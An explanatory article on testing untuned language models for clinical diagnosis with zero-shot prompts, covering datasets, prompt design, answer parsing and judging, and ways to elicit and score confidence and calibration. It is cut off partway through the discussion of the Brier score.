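# Zero-shot diagnostic prompting of general-purpose open language models on clinical text, and its use for finding failures

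## What does it mean to ask an untuned language model for a diagnosis?

Zero-shot diagnostic prompting is a way of testing a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on medical text. A researcher gives the model a description of a patient and asks it to name the diagnosis, without providing solved cases or extra training for the task. In many such tests, the researcher also asks the model how sure it is. The researcher then compares the reply with an answer that doctors or examiners have already settled on.

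In a typical case, invented here for illustration, the model receives a request for the most likely diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 100, followed by a short emergency note. The note describes a 24-year-old man with pain that began around the navel last night and has since moved to the lower right of the abdomen. He has no appetite, has vomited once, and has a temperature of 38.1 °C and a raised white blood cell count (a sign of infection or inflammation). The model answers "appendicitis, confidence 90". Appendicitis is an inflammation of the appendix, a small pouch at the start of the large bowel. The answer is probably right, because the note is close to a textbook description of appendicitis, but several other conditions look much the same on paper, and nobody in this example has pressed on the man's abdomen or looked at a scan.

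### The model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce a reply, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a model. They start with a network of simple connected units, feed it a very large amount of text, and adjust the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the output is wrong. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and produces a "base model".

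A base model continues text, so it may not answer a request for a diagnosis. Given the emergency note, it might write more of the note and add a made-up blood result. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on curated pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it follows requested tasks and formats, as *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes. Developers often also reward the replies that human raters prefer, which helps particularly with requests that come without examples, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) wanted models to request examinations and blood tests before committing to a diagnosis. They left two medical models out of that part of the study because those models lacked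 instruction tuning and could not carry out the task.

In this field, "untuned" therefore means only that the researcher has not tuned the model for the diagnostic task, and the model has usually had a great deal of other tuning.

Nor does "general-purpose" mean ignorant of medicine. Developers draw pre-training text from across the internet, and plenty of that text is medical. A medical model is typically the same sort of machine with additional training on medical material: Hager and colleagues tested Llama 2 Chat, a general model from Meta, beside Clinical Camel and Meditron, two medical models derived from Llama 2. For a more recent line-up, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, a test of early diagnosis in emergency patients, compared general models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with medical ones such as MedGemma-4B and OpenBioLLM-8B. (The 4B and 8B give the number of weights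 in billions, which is small by current standards.)

Models also differ in who holds the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which suits confidential records. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also come with their training data and training pipeline. Most open-weight releases leave these out. A researcher can keep an exact copy of an open-weight model and rerun a test on it years later, but without the training data can't look up whether it included the test questions.

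### The prompt

The prompt is the text that goes into a model. One can help a model with a task either by putting more into the prompt or by changing the model's weights.

The standard terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the case. A few-shot prompt adds some solved cases, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, which was as many as the prompt could hold. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights by training it further on labelled examples, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands.

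In the appendicitis case, a few-shot prompt would put perhaps five earlier notes, each with its diagnosis, above the note on the young man. The weights stay as they were. Delete the five notes from the next prompt and they have no further effect. Fine-tuning on ten thousand such notes, by contrast, produces a different model, and it will go on responding differently to every bare note it gets. (Some older papers use "zero-shot" for any test without a change of weights, even when the prompt contains examples. Brown and colleagues flag the ambiguity, and their narrower sense has become the usual one.)

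Solved examples show a model what sort of answer the researcher wants, as well as giving it medical hints. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person can be unsure what a request means without examples. They cite a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which doesn't specify the columns or the number of rows. "Give the diagnosis" is also unclear, because it doesn't specify whether to name one condition or six, or whether to include the diabetes a patient has had for twenty years. For this reason, Li and colleagues added a few-shot version of their test, with five examples in the short style of answer that they were going to mark. A model can fail a zero-shot test because it gets the medicine wrong or because the request was unclear, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

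### The text about the patient

Examination questions are the easiest material to get. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, collected 193,155 four-option questions from two Indian entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes the collection, dates the examination papers from 1991 to 2022. The questions average about 13 words, so most are a single sentence that barely describes a patient. They span 21 subjects and more than ten kinds of question, including picking the cause of a patient's condition, recalling facts, choosing a treatment and doing arithmetic. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the dataset under "Medical Diagnosis", but by its count about 20% of the test questions are dental and about 6% come from general medicine.

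Most of what the questions leave out is information about the patient. Pal and colleagues also removed every question that depended on an image or a table. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) points out that the right answer is always among the options, which no emergency department can assume, since a real patient's history is often incomplete and the signs ambiguous.

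A vignette is a short description of a patient written for a test or for teaching, like the one of the 24-year-old above. Vignettes read much more like medicine than a 13-word question does, but their writers know the answer before they start, and this affects what they include. Hager and colleagues observe that a typical vignette provides all the necessary information at the outset. The writer has already done the part of a doctor's job that involves deciding what to ask, where to press and which odd finding to ignore. Writing the case also lets a researcher change one detail, such as whether the patient's appendix has already been removed, and know that the right answer has to change with it.

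Researchers who need real records often use MIMIC-IV. Its data come from adult emergency and intensive-care patients treated at one Boston hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, from 2008 to 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). The current release covers about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospital stays, according to *M3*, an article on software for querying the database in ordinary language. A companion dataset, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), contains the free text of 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports. Users must complete a training course and sign a data use agreement to get the files.

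These records come from real patients, but they have gaps. The official MIMIC documentation lists no free-text notes beyond those two kinds, so there are no nurses' notes or letters from a family doctor. Li and colleagues note that there is also no conversation between doctor and patient. To protect privacy, software has replaced names and other identifying details with three underscores, and the database team has removed two sections of every discharge summary, Social History and Discharge Instructions. Johnson and colleagues describe the removed material as typically irrelevant to medical care, which seems too strong. The social history is where a doctor usually records how much a patient drinks, and heavy drinking is a common cause of pancreatitis, one of the conditions that researchers ask models to recognise from these records.

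The larger problem is hindsight, because a doctor writes a discharge summary after the stay is over and the outcome is known. A researcher therefore has to remove some of the text before using it as a test. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues (2025) selected sections for the prompt: the complaint, the medical and surgical history, the laboratory results and the imaging. They withheld the recorded diagnosis as the answer key. Li and colleagues kept only information timestamped at or before the patient's admission.

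Neither cut removes the conclusions doctors had already reached. In one complete record printed by Li and colleagues, a 60-year-old man's complaint on arrival is "SAH, Transfer". SAH stands for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, which another hospital had presumably found before transferring him. The scan report in the same record also names it, and it is the correct answer. The problem is milder for appendicitis. Of the 957 appendicitis patients Hager and colleagues drew from MIMIC-IV, 791 had a radiology report stating outright that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or full of fluid. When the prompt includes such a report, the task is closer to reading than to diagnosis.

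Whatever the source, a model given a single prompt must also diagnose from the note as it stands, without the back-and-forth of a real encounter. A doctor who is unsure about the young man can ask whether the pain got worse on the bumpy drive in, or wait three hours and examine him again.

### What counts as the diagnosis

The target is often the main, or primary, diagnosis, which Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues define as the condition chiefly responsible for the current hospital stay. Li and colleagues, for example, discuss a patient with cirrhosis, a long-standing scarring of the liver, who arrives confused. The reason for the visit is hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, so "cirrhosis" would be the wrong answer even though the patient has it.

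Doctors usually start with a differential, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. For the young man, it might list appendicitis, swollen lymph nodes in the abdomen, Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the bowel) and a kidney stone. A dangerous condition can be included even when it is unlikely, because missing it would be so harmful. Usually only one condition on the list turns out to be the cause. The list of diagnoses in a hospital record is different because the patient has every condition on it, such as pneumonia, diabetes and a broken wrist. The *EarlyDx* test requires this second kind of list.

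The researcher may instead fix the possible answers in advance, from four options in an examination question to the whole International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the coding system that hospitals use for records and bills. Fixed labels make answers easy to mark but lose detail. Li and colleagues counted 13,172 distinct diagnosis titles in their emergency records. Grouping these into broader ICD categories left 2,152, and a single category for fractures of the wrist and hand covers 210 of the original titles. The codes are also assigned for administrative purposes. Johnson and colleagues explain that in MIMIC-IV, trained staff review the signed notes after each stay and assign up to 39 codes, and that the hospital has little reason to get their order exactly right. A researcher who takes the first code as the main diagnosis therefore runs a small risk of being wrong.

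A diagnosis also depends on when it is made. The working diagnosis at admission rests on what is known by then, while the discharge diagnosis can draw on everything that happened afterwards. Suppose surgeons operate on the young man and find a healthy appendix and an inflamed bowel next to it. "Appendicitis" was a sensible working diagnosis at two in the morning, but a test that pairs early notes with discharge diagnoses will count it as an error.

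### The number after the diagnosis

The model generates a confidence score of 90 the same way it generates the word "appendicitis", as a likely continuation of the prompt and the answer so far. Unless someone has built a separate way to measure the model's confidence, the score isn't based on such a measurement. It may or may not reflect the model's real chances of being right. A score of 90 would naturally mean that about 90 of every 100 answers with that score are correct, and researchers can check this with calibration measures.

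Asking the model for a confidence score can help a doctor decide which diagnoses to recheck. Suppose she has twenty diagnoses, three of them wrong. If the three wrong ones are scored 40 and the others 90, she knows which to check first. If all twenty are scored 90, the model has made the same number of mistakes, but she can only recheck them all or trust them all, and on a busy night she will probably trust them. Tahermazandarani and colleagues start from the premise that any wrong answer is a risk, but one given with confidence is particularly likely to mislead the reader.

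They add that the safest reply is sometimes to give no diagnosis and say the information is insufficient. Emergency notes quite often call for that reply, though ordinary examination questions never do. If the note on the young man said only "abdominal pain since last night", "appendicitis, confidence 90" would be a bad answer, even if he turned out to have it.

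## How is a model made to give a diagnosis and a confidence score?

A test like this can include thousands of cases, so it is mostly automated. A program pastes each case into a fixed prompt, sends the prompt to the model, extracts the diagnosis and confidence score from the reply, and compares the diagnosis with the answer key. An error at any of these steps is usually counted as the model's mistake.

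The prompt below is invented but has the usual parts. The correct diagnosis is acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder that usually starts when a gallstone blocks its outlet.

> You are an experienced physician. Read the emergency note and name the single most likely diagnosis.
>
> Note: Woman, 46. Constant pain under the right ribs for 18 hours, starting after dinner. Vomited twice. Temperature 38.4 °C. Her breath catches when the examiner presses below the ribs. White blood cells raised. Ultrasound: several gallstones, gallbladder wall 6 mm thick.
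>
> If the note is not enough to go on, write "insufficient information" as the diagnosis.
>
> Reply with these two lines and nothing else:
> Diagnosis: [one condition]
> Confidence: [whole number from 0 to 100, the chance that the diagnosis is right]

### The instruction, the case and the allowed answers

Prompts often open with a line that gives the model a role, but this line seems to matter little. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, used "You are an experienced physician" with all six models they tested on MedMCQA questions. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing examination. Adding "You are a medical expert" to the start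 of the prompt hardly changed accuracy.

Writing the case text involves choices, because much of a hospital record is a table of numbers that someone has to turn into sentences. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024) did this for 660 hospital patients with a template that listed vital signs and blood results one after another. The template described every patient as "getting worse", so the wording around the numbers also had some clinical content.

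Next, the researcher decides which answers to allow. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) used both a fixed list and free text. The model chose among four abdominal diseases for real emergency records and named the diagnosis in free text for examination cases. A short list makes the task much easier. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance* (2024) found that models did better with listed options, and attributes this to the options cutting thousands of possible diagnoses down to a few. If the four options are diseases of the appendix, gallbladder, pancreas and large bowel, the site of the pain already narrows the choice considerably.

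Free text avoids this but is hard to score when the answer key is a fixed list. *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis* (2026) describes zero-shot models that replied with plausible diagnoses in their own wording, or with a mixture of categories. The researchers had to map these replies to a closed set of orthopaedic labels, which added errors. The answer key can also be vaguer than the model's answer. In one set of emergency cases used in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a reference diagnosis reads "fever, unspecified fever cause", so a model that named a particular infection would be marked wrong. With the same method, GPT-5-mini scored 93.6% on common abdominal conditions and 26.7% on this set. You, Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the broad labels, though the cases also seem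 to be harder.

A model has to guess if its list of options doesn't include a way to decline. To test for this, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", placed at a random position. They counted any other choice as a hallucination, meaning an invented answer. The design is flawed because replacing an option doesn't remove any information from the question itself. A student who knew the answer and saw that it was missing would want to choose "none of these", which wasn't offered. Some of the supposed hallucinations may therefore be attempts to pick the nearest remaining option. Deleting the examination findings from the case would test more directly whether the model recognizes missing information.

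### Temperature and compressed weights

The probabilities from which the software picks each token come from raw scores, called logits. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the pick is:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/T)}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$. At temperature $T=1$ the software samples tokens according to the model's own probabilities, and at $T=0$ it always takes the most probable one. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that begins "appendicitis" and 0.4 to one that begins "Crohn's disease", every run at $T=0$ gives appendicitis. About three runs in ten give Crohn's disease at $T=0.5$, and four in ten do at $T=1$.

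Tahermazandarani and colleagues set the temperature to 0 so that others could repeat their runs, as did Bentegeac and colleagues. Boie and colleagues left it at the default of 1, which has the advantage of being closer to what a user gets. They collected only one answer per question, however, so some of their errors are probably due to chance. Chance variation largely averages out over a whole test, and accuracy barely changed when Bentegeac and colleagues reran their test at 0.5. The setting matters more when a study presents single cases as examples of failure or compares two versions of one case.

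Open models often run in a compressed form. Developers typically release each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. Quantisation compresses the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which loses some precision but lets the model fit on a cheaper machine. Tahermazandarani and colleagues ran their two open models at four bits on a single modest graphics card, while OpenAI ran the GPT models on its own servers at a precision of its choosing. Compression could therefore explain part of a gap between the open models and the GPT models, though probably not a large part. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, ran eight models at roughly five bits, and cites his own earlier finding that compression has little effect on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A researcher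 can check the effect on a given test by rerunning a sample of cases with the uncompressed model.

### Getting the answer out of the reply

Suppose that four runs of the invented prompt produce four different replies, and that the program looks for the two labelled lines in each one and accepts a diagnosis only if it exactly matches the name in the answer key.

| Reply | What the program records | Medically |
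|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: Acute cholecystitis. Confidence: 90 | Correct, confidence 90 | Right |
| Findings fit acute cholecystitis, though cholangitis needs ruling out. I'd put it at 85–90%. | Nothing | Right |
| Diagnosis: Inflamed gallbladder due to a stone. Confidence: 90 | Wrong, confidence 90 | Right |
| Diagnosis: Gallstones. Confidence: 90 | Wrong, confidence 90 | Incomplete |

The program marks one of the four answers correct, whereas a surgeon would mark three correct. Researchers worry most about errors made with high confidence, and the program records two at a confidence of 90, but one of those answers is correct.

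The second reply is a parsing failure. Parsing means extracting the diagnosis and the number from the text, usually with a regular expression (a search pattern such as "the word Confidence, a colon, then digits"). A looser pattern that accepts any disease name would find two here, because the reply also mentions cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. Numbers can also be ambiguous. If a model is asked for a score from 0 to 100 and replies "0.9", that could mean 90% or 0.9%. Bentegeac and colleagues gave their models an exact sentence to fill in ("The correct answer is: [letter]. My confidence level is: [number].") and used GPT-4o to read any reply that didn't match it. This saves most of the data, but some scores then depend on how a second model reads the reply.

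Dropping the unreadable replies can bias the result. In Cacioli's study, which used trivia questions, the program failed to read 18.8% of the replies with correct answers but only 10.1% of those with wrong answers. Leaving them out understated the models' accuracy, and marking them all wrong would have understated it further. Unreadable replies can also come mostly from one model. With one of Cacioli's two prompts, the program could read 99.8% of the replies from Mistral 7B but only 13.5% of those from a small DeepSeek model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Studies should therefore report the number of unreadable replies for each model.

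### Deciding whether the answer matches

The third reply in the table fails only because of strict string matching, and a list of synonyms would fix it. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026) drew up such lists in advance from standard medical vocabularies. Two people who didn't know which model wrote each answer then applied the lists, with almost perfect agreement. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) accepted abbreviations, synonyms and Polish–English equivalents, and judged a diagnosis by its wording even when it came with an ICD code.

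"Gallstones" is harder, because it isn't a synonym. Many people have gallstones and no inflammation. A doctor who thought this patient had only gallstones might send her home with painkillers and a date for surgery, while cholecystitis usually means antibiotics and an operation within days. The marking rules in use would treat the reply differently:

- Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, relied on physicians who accepted a diagnosis if it was close enough for the right treatment to start safely. "Gallstones" would probably fail.
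- *TrustMed-RL* (2026) gives half credit for an explicit part of the reference diagnosis, such as its cause, without the disease itself. If the key reads "acute calculous cholecystitis" (calculous means "due to stones"), "gallstones" gets half a point. If it reads "acute cholecystitis", it arguably gets nothing.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a test on real chest-pain cases, produced 15,600 results, too many for physicians to grade by hand. The usual solution is to have another language model judge whether two diagnoses mean the same thing. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) did this for general-knowledge questions because exact matching rejected too many right answers. For the chest-pain cases, a model judge's grades correlated with a physician's at 0.74 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Grades based on sorting the diagnoses into categories by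 keyword correlated at only 0.36 to 0.66.

It is less clear how far these judges can be trusted. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with a physician in 96.5% of 200 cases, and most of the disagreements were about how specific an answer had to be. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement with experts of 66% to 96% across 13 studies of various medical tasks. In one of those studies, the same judge's agreement was 83% when matching any one expert was enough, but 51% when compared with the majority of experts. Human judgments also vary. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models came closer to the original expert panels than a second human panel did, although the second panel scored only 30 cases.

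The direction of a judge's errors matters more than their number. In *ROUNDS* (2026), two resident physicians checked 70 judged diagnoses. The judge rarely missed a valid match, but the physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. The sample is small, but a judge like that hides failures by counting wrong diagnoses as correct, whereas string matching counts some correct diagnoses as wrong. A careful study could report the failure rate under each method, as rough lower and upper limits.

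Judges may also prefer text written by models. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (2026) found that judges from three model families favoured replies from a GPT-4 system over clinicians' drafts. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* found no such bias for diagnoses in 37 patients, perhaps because a two-word diagnosis is too short to have much style.

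### Ways to ask for the confidence

Models were originally trained to give confidence scores. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so if it got 30% of a type right, every question of that type was labeled 30. They called the model's stated confidence "verbalized probability" and expected that models would need such training to produce good scores.

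In 2023, researchers tried asking models for a probability without first training them to base it on their record on similar cases. Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 Chat. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of asking. Zero-shot medical tests also skip this training, though the request is much the same as in 2022.

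The simplest method is to ask for the diagnosis and the confidence score in the same reply, as in the invented prompt. The reply can also be structured, for instance in JSON, a text format in which each item has a named field. Some software can force a model to keep to such a format, which prevents most parsing failures. The order of the fields matters because a model writes from left to right. If "confidence" comes before "diagnosis", the model generates the score before it has generated the diagnosis that the score is meant to rate.

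Other researchers ask for the confidence score in a second prompt. Boie and colleagues first had the model explain and choose an answer, then sent the question and answer back with a request for a score from 0 to 100. Their wording isn't ideal because it tells the model to "rate the uncertainty of the proposed answer" on a scale where 100 means definitely certain. A model that took "uncertainty" literally would give its least certain answers the highest scores. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a safer prompt that defines scores of 0, 70 and 100.

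When a second prompt asks for the confidence score, the score may also depend on whether the answer is presented as the model's own. Xiong and colleagues put the answer into a new session as a "possible answer", reasoning that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares prompts that attribute the same answer to either the model or the user, and reports that models are overconfident in their own responses.

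A third approach is to ask for several guesses with a probability for each. Xiong and colleagues credit it to Tian and colleagues, who drew on the finding in psychology that people are less overconfident when they think of alternatives. The approach also made most of their models less overconfident. It suits medicine because the reply looks like a differential diagnosis: cholecystitis 70%, cholangitis 15%, pancreatitis 10%, stomach ulcer 5%. Evaluators then usually score the top guess and its probability.

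Some researchers have models state their confidence in words instead of numbers. Tian and colleagues converted phrases such as "almost certain" into probabilities using a survey of 123 people. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases, each with its range, in a second prompt that includes the model's earlier answer. Cacioli used nearly the same wording as an opening instruction, and accuracy in five of his seven instruction-tuned models fell from between 59% and 76% to below 5%. The likely reason is that his prompt instructs the model to rate "the answer above" but contains neither an answer nor a request for one. A table of scores alone would wrongly suggest that the models had lost their knowledge of trivia.

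Confidence scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale, however the researcher asks for them. Xiong and colleagues saw mostly multiples of five between 80 and 100. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), 13,121 of 15,000 replies on a 0-to-100 scale were 90 or higher, and scores from three differently worded requests barely agreed. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) reports average confidence of 0.856 for zero-shot prompts on tables of patient data and 0.937 for few-shot ones, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Because the scores are so close together, a small shift can greatly change how many pass a cut-off. With the same model, a study that counted only errors with a confidence of at least 0.9 could find few using zero-shot prompts and a great many using few-shot ones.

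### Measuring confidence without asking

The main alternative is to read the token probabilities. In a multiple-choice test, the researcher records the probability of the answer letter at the point where the model writes it. Bentegeac and colleagues used this probability directly, while Tahermazandarani and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the option letters to add up to 1. The two methods can give quite different results. If a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to A, 0.05 to the other letters combined and 0.5 to starting a sentence with "The", its confidence in A is 0.45 by the first method and 0.9 by the second.

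Using token probabilities as the confidence score requires access to them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has them, but with a closed model, access depends on the developer. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because those models' interfaces didn't supply them. Tian and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Bentegeac and colleagues about whether token probabilities are a better guide than the confidence a model states in its answer.

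Confidence is harder to score when the diagnosis is free text because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a token probability measures uncertainty about the wording as well as about the claim. "Acute cholecystitis", "cholecystitis" and "inflamed gallbladder" can each have a low probability even when their combined probability is high. One way to avoid this is to name the diagnosis in the prompt and read the probability of a one-word verdict. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, has the model propose an answer and then takes the probability that it calls the answer true. Gao and colleagues asked whether the patient had a given disease, with "A. Yes" and "B. No" as the options. The resulting probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 would classify every patient as not having the disease. Lowering the cut-off wouldn't have helped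 much, because the scores hardly distinguished patients with the disease from those without it.

Li, Shung and Stadie measure confidence before the model gives any diagnosis. Their prompt offers two letters, one for answering now and one for seeking more information, and the confidence score is the probability the model assigns to the letter for answering now. They prefer this to asking for a number because a model that writes "80%" has also assigned some probability to writing "80%", and it isn't obvious which of the two should count as its confidence.

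Repeated sampling needs no inside access at all. The researcher runs the same prompt $M$ times at a temperature above 0 and counts how often the new answers $\hat{Y}_i$ agree with the original answer $\tilde{Y}$. Xiong and colleagues write this as

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If seven of ten runs agree on cholecystitis, the confidence is 0.7. The price is ten times the computing, and the matching problem returns, since something has to decide whether "gallstones" counts as agreement. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, also compare answers across eight rewordings of the prompt. They warn that a model can be perfectly consistent and wrong, for example when every run lacks the same piece of evidence.

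Perplexity extends the token method to a whole phrase. It measures how surprising a text of $n$ tokens is to a model, given what came before:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid \text{case}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

If a diagnosis has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, its perplexity is 10, the same as if each token had a probability of 0.1. A lower perplexity means a less surprising diagnosis. One model can score a diagnosis made by another, so the method also works for closed systems. Hirosawa and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2 had suggested for 392 published cases. Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43, against 133 for incorrect ones. But the method didn't reliably rank the correct diagnosis above the best-scoring wrong one. This may be partly because a rare disease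 with an unusual name has a high perplexity even when the patient has the disease.

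## How are the diagnosis and the stated confidence scored?

For each case, a program reads the model's reply and records two numbers. The model's confidence, $c_i$, is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mark, $y_i$, is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The usual measures of confidence need only these two numbers, so any study that collects both can report them, but developers mostly don't. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

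Two hypothetical models illustrate what the measures detect. Each diagnoses the same 100 notes and gets 70 right. Model A always states 90% confidence. Model B states 90% on 60 notes, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% on the other 40, of which it gets 16 right. A doctor who rechecks the 40 notes on which Model B was less confident will find 24 of its 30 mistakes. Model A's confidence is the same for every note, so it doesn't help her choose which ones to recheck.

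### Scoring the diagnosis

Accuracy is the share of right answers, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$. It is 0.70 for both models, so it can't tell them apart.

Some tests ask a yes-or-no question instead, such as whether a patient has appendicitis or whether a note contains a mistake. There are then two ways to be right, true positives (TP) and true negatives (TN), and two ways to be wrong, false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). The standard measures are

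$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. If doctors act on any estimate of 10% or more, ADNEX flags 414 of 434 women with cancer (sensitivity 0.95) and clears 296 of 460 women without it (specificity 0.64). The accuracy of 0.79 does not distinguish the 164 false alarms from the 20 missed cancers, which are probably the worse kind of error for a cancer test.

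F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive answers that are right. It leaves out the true negatives, so it depends on which answer the researcher treats as positive. ADNEX's 894 predictions score 0.82, but the same predictions score 0.76 if "benign" is the positive answer. Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 measures against two criteria, and F1 is the only one that fails both. The first is that the correct probabilities should get the best expected score. The second is that a measure should either assess only statistical performance or properly weigh the harms of different errors.

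### Scoring the confidence

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is $|0.70-0.90|=0.20$. Model B is right on 54 of the 60 notes where it states 90% confidence and on 16 of the 40 where it states 40%. Its accuracy matches its confidence in both bins, so its ECE is 0. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

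A model's confidence can have an ECE of 0 and still not be useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that any constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy scores 0. For example, a model that was right on 70% of notes and gave 70% confidence on every note would score 0, but a doctor couldn't use its confidence to choose which notes to recheck.

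AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) fills this gap. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}\{c_i>c_j\}+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\{c_i=c_j\}\Bigr)$$

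where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Both models have $70\times30=2{,}100$ such pairs. Every pair is a tie for Model A, which gives 0.50, no better than tossing a coin. Model B wins $54\times24=1{,}296$ pairs, ties on $54\times6+16\times24=708$ and loses the other 96. Its AUROC is $(1{,}296+354)/2{,}100$, or about 0.79.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If Model B halved all its confidences, to 45% and 20%, it would keep its 0.79 and become badly underconfident. (Medical papers also use AUROC for something else, namely how well a model separates patients with a disease from patients without it. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.)

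The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Model A scores $0.7\times0.1^2+0.3\times0.9^2=0.25$, and Model B scores 0.15. Unlike ECE, the Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. One can split it into these parts:

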